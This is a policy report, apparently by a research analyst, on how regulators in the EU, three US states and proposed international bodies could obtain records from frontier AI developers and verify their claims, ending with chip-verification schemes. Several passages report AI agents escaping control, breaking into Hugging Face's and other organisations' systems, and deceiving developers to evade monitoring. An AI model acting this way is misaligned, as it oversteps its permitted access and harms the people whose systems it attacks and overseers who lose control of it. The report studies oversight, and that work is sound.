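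The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, select people from a list drawn up after an open call, or hire them through public procurement. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because few organisations can test frontier models and many of them have worked with the developers. METR, for instance, accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. The regulation does not ban experts with such ties, so the Commission can still appoint one if it considers the tie minor.

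A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. Syria stalled chemical weapons inspectors for nearly two years by refusing one expert a visa, but a developer could not easily stall the Commission by objecting to an expert.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file on condition that they keep it confidential. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts this period, up to a limit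 of ten years plus any time spent in court.

Even before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. A refusal to supply records might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still have to show the risk, which may be hard without the records.

### The first requests

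The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is much more likely.

One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. According to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions also covered whether developers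 run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

In the other set of requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules and what data they had used for training. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies that received requests were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv, those asked about copyright had either not published the training data summary that the act requires or not answered the Commission's informal questions.

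Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists on 9 November that all the leading developers had answered and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. That is a much better response rate than the UN's human rights experts get from companies. But one round of letters to a few closely watched companies is weak evidence that the power to compel answers made the difference, and a reply may still omit important information.

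The Commission also wanted to know more about the summer's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack and break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, according to Euronext. Constantin relays a report by Luca Bertuzzi, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that both companies then handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

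On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there may have been an earlier round.

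According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said she was asking again because the Commission had received incident reports but lacked the full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A fine can make a company hand over its incident log, but the log will not include incidents that its staff never noticed.

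On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Formal proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

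### A "simple request" that required an answer

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request without penalty, although anything it says in reply must be correct. The title therefore raised doubts about whether developers had to reply.

The AI Act also contains this kind of request, but only for AI systems. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office new powers over certain systems, mostly products whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to tell anyone who receives a simple request that there is "no obligation to provide the information requested". Agence Europe's *Second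 compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* shows that this exemption was already in a compromise text that the member states negotiated.

Article 91, which covers models, has no such category. The August letters asked about model providers' duties, so Article 91 applied and the developers had to reply, whatever the letters were titled. Mondaq also describes the letters as legally binding.

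A company that didn't reply would probably have faced few immediate consequences, though. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second letter if the first goes unanswered, and that a company risks a fine for not replying only after the second. Article 101 does not require a second letter, so the Commission seems to have chosen this approach, perhaps carrying it over from competition law. If the Commission fined a company for ignoring the first letter, the company could argue that its title was misleading, and a court might reduce the fine.

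### Models that never reach the market

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can therefore apply to OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, if OpenAI has offered a model in Europe. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model it had never released. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

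A Commission official took a broader view. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is hard to reconcile with the act, under which a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI failed to stop its model from breaking into Hugging Face's servers, but that does not amount to supplying the model to Hugging Face.

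People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is a better argument. Both companies sell other models in Europe and have to assess and reduce those models' risks. If a company relies on the same security team and monitoring for all its models, an escape by an unreleased one is evidence of how safely it handles the rest. The Commission could then request records of the escape as information it needs to judge compliance. It would have a much weaker case for testing the unreleased model itself.

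The Commission probably cannot test Mythos 5.1 either, at least while Anthropic offers it only to American partners, because the Commission has no clear right to test a model that nobody in the EU can buy.

### Records outside Europe

A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years after its release and gives it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. A basic set of documents is therefore held by a representative under the jurisdiction of European courts.

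However, the provider wrote those documents for regulators. Its incident log, staff messages and raw test results stay on its own servers, and a representative may be an outside firm with no access to them. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine only the provider, so a representative risks less by giving an incomplete answer.

A provider must answer a request under Article 91 even if it keeps the records in California, because the duty applies to the company wherever it stores its files. To enforce the duty, the Commission has to rely on fines and on the provider's wish to keep selling in Europe. As in American audit regulation, the threat of losing a large market may be more effective than a fine. Neither would help much if the American government forbade the company to answer, for instance by imposing export controls like those of June 2026 on weights or security records.

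### Whether officials may enter

The AI Office can enter a developer's offices only under Article 75a, when it investigates an AI system, and not under Articles 91 to 93. During such an investigation, its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, if necessary with the police. A judge has to approve the entry first where national law requires it.

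| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer a request | yes | only if the AI Office makes it by formal decision |
| Maximum fine for a false answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Entry to premises | no | yes, within the EU |
| Power to order a company to keep records | not in Articles 91–93 | yes |

The gap may be smaller in practice. ChatGPT is an AI system made by the company that developed its model, so the AI Office could probably inspect OpenAI's European offices over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, such as systems for law enforcement or border management, but none covers an ordinary chatbot. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it finds only for the purpose of the act, which includes the duties on models.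 But it must tell the company the subject of the inspection, and a court might object if the AI Office used a minor complaint about a chatbot as a pretext to search training records.

The Commission has more experience of such inspections under other laws. From 2 to 5 December 2025, its officials carried out an unannounced inspection of Temu, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, at premises in Ireland. They acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which concerns companies that receive support from non-EU governments. Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) report that in July 2026 the Commission accused Temu's owner, PDD Holdings, and its EU operator of failing to cooperate. According to its preliminary findings, they had not complied with several requests for information about the management of Temu's EU business, its IT systems and specific business records.

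Even after entering the building, the officials still depended on Temu for part of what they wanted. But the company had no time to prepare, and the officials could ask for more while they were there. By contrast, when the AI Office investigates a model, it sends a letter with a deadline, and the developer has weeks to choose and collect the files.

A case under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation suggests that entering a developer's European office might help officials get access to its American servers, though access would not be automatic. European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, objected to giving the Commission access to staff emails stored in China. In 2024 the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand. The AI Office could similarly ask a developer's staff in Dublin to open files they can normally reach from their desks,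 though the developer would probably challenge this in court.

### Who checks the answers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a report by the research and campaign group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Digital Omnibus has since given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise.

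A small staff can send letters and read the replies, but checking whether the replies are true takes much more work. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others point out that the act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about compute use and test results. An access decision would let the AI Office repeat a developer's tests, but checking compute use would require evidence about the chips, which access to a single model does not provide.

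Employees could tell the AI Office what a developer left out of its answers, and Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. If an employee revealed that a test report had been omitted, the Office could ask for that report by name, and could fine the developer if it falsely denied having it.

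## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California could send inspectors to their offices without asking another government, but it has not given anyone that job. The safety laws for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on what developers publish and report about themselves. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

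The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country.

### What developers have to hand over

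The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

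SB 53 does not require developers to keep an incident log, test transcripts or training records. A developer can therefore delete most of the evidence an inspector would want, unless it has promised in its own framework to keep that evidence.

Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In this respect SB 53 is better than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover unreleased models. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no right to see the assessment behind it.

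Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. An incident also counts if it causes catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that attack was probably reportable only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in this way. If the office receives no reports in a year, it cannot tell whether developers had no such incidents, failed to notice them or decided that they did not count.

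SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific danger to the public. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that brings it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and pay a share of the cost of running the law.

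The amendments to New York's RAISE Act seem to have removed a useful state power. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. In the final version, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This arrangement is modelled on California's, where the state has no right to see the unredacted protocol.

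| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Statement of ownership | no | yes | yes |
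| Annual independent audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

These penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, or $1 million every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1.4 billion at that rate. Unlike the American chemical weapons act, SB 53 does not make each day of delay a new violation. Illinois has a daily penalty of $1,000, or $365,000 a year, but only for a missing or false ownership statement. The state therefore has to hope that the publicity of a lawsuit deters developers more than the fines do.

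### One audit in Illinois

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an auditor to judge whether a developer has substantially kept the promises in its framework. For example, if a developer released four models last year and had promised to test whether each model could help with biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor would have to judge whether the developer substantially kept that promise.

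The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. No official has to approve the choice, and the developer may keep the same auditor for years or change auditors every time. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029.

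The auditor has a right to see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published in redacted form. This clearly covers the four test reports. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. This is a form of managed access, but an auditor who cannot take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of files or to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The act does not explicitly give the auditor a right to question staff or test a model, so the auditor would have to negotiate both.

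The audit does not cover the part of the act that requires developers to report incidents. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The auditor can therefore make a good case that it needs the incident log.

A developer might withhold one of four test reports, saying that it contains trade secrets. This is a poor excuse, because the act protects trade secrets by letting the developer control how the auditor reads a document. But the act gives the auditor no power to fine the developer or take it to court. The auditor can report the refusal as a material deviation from the act, or decline to certify the results. It has no duty to tell the state about the refusal, and its confidentiality agreement may forbid it from doing so.

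The developer could also dismiss the auditor after seeing an unfavourable draft and hire another firm. The act does not prohibit this, and the developer has to publish a report only once it has received one. The rule that payment may not depend on the result gives the auditor some protection, but a developer could probably find another reason for the dismissal. Requiring developers to announce every change of auditor and the reason for it would make such dismissals much riskier.

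Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact passages. Another section of the act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit or with the developer's consent.

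The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an auditor perform the audit the act requires, but the act does not list withholding a record from the auditor as a separate violation. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the fourth test report was not the required audit, and the developer would reply that the report was not reasonably necessary. The state should win that argument over a test of biological weapons risks, but it would have more difficulty if the missing record were one file among thousands. If the state won, the developer would pay at most $1 million for a first violation.

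### Who can demand records without a lawsuit

Neither California's SB 53 nor Illinois's SB 315 lets officials enter a developer's offices or search its servers. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but only the attorney general can sue over a missing or false one. After a hearing, the Illinois emergency management agency can impose the daily penalty for a missing ownership statement, but it relies on the attorney general for all other enforcement.

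California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate matters within their jurisdiction and subpoena documents and witnesses. This power is older than SB 53 and may be more useful than anything in it. If a company ignores a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and then punish it for contempt if it still refuses. Courts generally enforce these subpoenas without evidence of a violation, as long as the records are relevant to a proper investigation. The attorney general could therefore demand a developer's incident log and question its engineers under oath, which the British institute cannot do. The director of the Office of Emergency Services might have the same power, if the office counts as a department under that law.

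In Illinois, the attorney general can subpoena records when investigating suspected consumer fraud, which could include false claims about safety. For other violations of SB 315, the attorney general would probably have to sue first and then get the records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents. Discovery can take many months, and the state needs some evidence before it can sue.

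New York's new office comes closest to being an inspection body. Government Technology reports that it will assess large developers and publish its findings every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's authority to make and enforce rules as broad, though according to Davis Polk the attorney general will enforce some of the duties. The department it belongs to already examines banks and insurers, so it employs people who know how to check a company's records. It is not yet clear whether the office can examine AI developers in a similar way. If it made a rule giving its staff a right of entry, a developer would probably challenge in court whether the legislature had authorised the rule.

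### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one to operate in the state. The organisations may accept payment from the companies they assess, at market rates. They must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at any developer.

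An earlier version of the law gave developers a much stronger reason to volunteer for an assessment. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The change was probably wise, since a developer could have used a lenient certificate to defend itself against claims by people its model had harmed, but fewer developers will now ask for an assessment.

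The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit. They must keep the documents that support their findings for ten years. Their report must list any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, so a developer could not withhold files and still get a report that looked complete. However, the auditor gives this report only to the audited company.

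AB 1405 might not improve the Illinois audits, because it exempts audits required by any other statute that takes effect before it does. Illinois could easily amend its own act to include the rule about gaps in access. The rule would do more good there than in California, because Illinois developers must publish their audit reports.

The agency may investigate a registered auditor after a complaint and can remove it from the register. The American audit inspectors described earlier, by contrast, choose audits to examine whether or not anyone has complained. An agency that waits for complaints will rarely hear about a lenient auditor, because the developer is content and outsiders have not seen the files. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of this limited scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

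### Whether a company should choose its auditor

Developers have practical reasons to prefer a contracted auditor over a state inspector. Few people can judge the safety of a frontier model, and private firms can pay them more than a state can. A contractor can start within weeks and work on the developer's premises. If the auditor leaks a secret, the developer can sue for breach of contract. The developer also pays for the audit, so taxpayers don't have to. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as part of a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification. A state without its own inspectors could hardly make that move without private firms.

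According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, was concerned that AI auditing is immature and costly. This is a fair reason not to rely heavily on audit reports in 2028, but auditors will not gain much experience unless someone hires them. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both California bills as a "thoughtful and durable framework" for building an auditing system.

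Critics object to auditors being paid by the developers they audit. Sexton raised this objection about the federal bills, and it applies equally to Illinois. The rule against paying auditors by results does not help much, because an auditor's largest reward for a mild report is next year's contract. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, which collapsed the next year, and slightly more for providing it with other services. It is unclear whether SB 315's ban on "financial interest" would stop an AI auditor from selling a developer other services, or from accepting free use of its models as METR did.

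Good experimental evidence supports the critics' view. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran a two-year experiment. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution. An auditor's judgement of an AI developer is harder to check than a pollution reading, so it is probably easier to slant a report in the client's favour.

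Illinois could adopt most of this design without giving up private auditors. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. It could draw each auditor at random from a list of approved firms, perhaps the one California is about to compile. The draw would not be very random with only a handful of qualified firms, but a firm that did not depend on the developer for its next contract would have less to lose by insisting on the fourth test report.

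### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want a single federal policy to replace state AI laws, a step known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Government Technology, the order also puts federal broadband money at risk for states that do not comply. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as Jones Walker notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

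Congress has struggled to legislate on AI, as the poor prospects of the draft Great American AI Act show. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's statement *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

Unusually, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore stop a developer from telling California about an incident, and the state might never learn that the clause existed.

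California and Illinois let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. The White House accord, in which companies promised to hire external auditors, would not qualify because it has no legal force.

A federal law could improve on the state laws if it gave inspectors the access that the states have left out. If Congress merely overrode the state laws, developers would no longer have any statutory duty to undergo an outside audit, and state attorneys general would have much less reason to subpoena safety records.

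## Proposals for an international AI inspection body

By December 2026, several governments had called for an international body to oversee frontier AI, but their published proposals gave it no right to enter developers' premises or demand their records. Researchers had designed much more intrusive systems. Most would need the consent of the United States, whose president had rejected the idea of such a body.

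### What governments proposed

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an AI safety board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a "technology stability board" with ministers from the G7. He said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said the need for a global board had become more urgent. Global News (2026) reports that he did not directly answer when asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical.

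Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a broader appeal on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Its signatories also want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators "sufficient access". They do not say who would make the testing mandatory or decide how much access is sufficient.

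The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch of the joint statement on frontier AI. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, and neither did Japan and India, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Nearly all frontier developers therefore have their headquarters in countries that did not sign.

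"Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors, or only helping national regulators share findings. Støre seems to have meant inspectors, since Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that he compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But the statement is not binding and does not create an agency, a testing regime or the thresholds it mentions, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

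Trump spoke at the UN General Assembly the day after the launch. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio addresses* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The companies were more open to international oversight than their government. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had called in June for an international organisation that could enable coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. But the export controls that Washington imposed on Anthropic that month show that a willing developer may not be free to admit foreigners.

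The signatories could start by inspecting data centres on their own territory. American companies have planned large ones in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both signatories, and neither government needs American permission to inspect a building in its own country. The United States could respond by attaching conditions to its chip exports, but these sites would still be a good place to try out inspections before asking for access to a developer's headquarters.

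### A scientific panel without access

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members publish a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They have no right of access to developers' records, models or staff.

On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the panel warned that, if current trends continue, AI agents could learn to recognise and get around their developers' safety limits. The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. It said developers should restrict the tools their agents can use, record and monitor what the agents do, and be able to shut them down.

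The panel could use the published report by the researchers OpenAI had invited in, but it had no right to see the transcripts behind it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to join the panel's work, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة*. They would bring useful knowledge, but employees cannot hand over confidential files without their employer's permission. The panel would probably help an inspector most by advising on which records developers should keep. If developers followed its advice to record their agents' activity, there would at least be records to inspect.

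### The Financial Stability Board as a model

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and has a small secretariat in Basel. Members agree by consensus on what each should do to make its banks and markets safer. Under the board's charter, these commitments create no legal rights or obligations.

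The Financial Stability Board relies on its members to carry out what they agree. For example, it publishes a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world economy. National regulators then make those banks hold more capital, using powers that their own legislatures gave them. The board itself cannot demand a British bank's loan records, although the Bank of England can do so under British law.

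Members also agree to peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine how well a member has implemented the agreed standards and publish recommendations. The reviewers examine the regulator's rules and methods, not individual banks. A member that ignores the recommendations faces criticism but no fine. In 2011 the board went further and publicly named Libya and Venezuela as non-cooperative on standards for sharing information. Neither was an important financial centre, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the board could pressure a country like the United States.

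This dependence on members slows the board. The G20 made cheaper and faster cross-border payments a priority in 2020. Six years later, the Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border* (2026) still described progress as depending on effective implementation in each jurisdiction.

The board can warn more quickly. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system. He added that many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

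Canada's technology stability board could adopt the same design, and its members could agree that a public inspector should be able to read every frontier developer's incident log. The EU's AI Office could demand the log from a company that sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, but the British institute and the American testing centre would still have to ask for it. A peer review could report that the American centre cannot demand records, but this is already known, and the US government could ignore the report.

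The Financial Stability Board model works in finance because nearly every member had a bank regulator with strong powers before the board existed. The country with the most important AI developers has no comparable AI regulator, so a similar board would have little to coordinate there.

The crisis management groups used in bank regulation would be a useful model for an AI board. In each group, regulators from a large bank's home country and from other countries where it does much of its business share confidential information about that bank. The board could set up a similar group for each developer. If the AI Office obtained an incident log, British testers in the group might learn from it which failures to look for. Members would first need a confidentiality agreement, because a developer would reasonably object if its security weaknesses circulated among twenty governments.

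### Inspecting the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies AI risk, examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They say most of the verification technology will need years of development, but physical inspection can often take its place.

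Proposals for an international inspection body are most convincing on how to find out where AI chips are. Each country would declare the data centres that house AI chips and keep a registry of the chips' owners. Inspectors would visit, check the serial numbers of a random sample and install cameras to check that nobody moved chips between visits. Guards could jointly monitor the entrances, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and inspections could be ready within a year, though millions of chips already exist and nobody has tracked them centrally.

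The high-tech alternative is a chip that can prove its location. Several servers send it a signal and time the reply. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply but not speed it up. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips secure enough to prevent this are at least two years away.

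Counting chips does not show what they are computing. Inspectors could find out by having the developer declare each job and then repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. This requires access to the developer's code, which may be among its most valuable secrets.

Scher and Thiergart describe another method that needs no code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because sending text requires little data. But the slow connections would make it hard to combine groups for a large training run, since they would have to keep exchanging corrections to the whole model.

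Sending corrections to a model's parameters takes far more data than sending text. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of corrections at two bytes each comes to two terabytes. A link that carries one megabyte per second would take 23 days to send it once, but could carry hundreds of thousands of words of text every second. Developers could compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so inspectors would have to set the data limit with a wide margin. A strict limit would also hinder legitimate services that produce images or video.

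In this case physical inspection can replace immature technology, since cameras and visits can confirm that nobody has added a faster cable. But inspectors can rule out only one forbidden use this way, and they learn almost nothing about what else the developer did with its chips. They also need the data centre's operator to let them in, rewire the building and leave their cameras running, and the host state has to allow all of this. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support from the start. Under their proposal, a body without compulsory power would have to secure that support itself, which may take longer than the few years engineers might need to solve the technical problem.

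Inspectors can get some of the evidence without the host state's help. Satellite images can show the construction of large data centres, but not whether the computers inside are AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could count their output if the countries where they are located agreed. If the factories had shipped a million chips to American buyers and American developers declared 900,000, the inspectors would know that 100,000 were unaccounted for, but they would still need help to find them.

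### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. If fully developed, each layer would cover all four verification tasks described at the start, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. They note that intelligence work may be feasible without the other side's consent. The other entries in the last column below follow from where the equipment and staff are located.

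| Layer | Evidence | Who has to cooperate | Without the host state's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | signed records of what each chip ran | chip designers, manufacturers and operators | very little, unless chips need a foreign licence to keep running |
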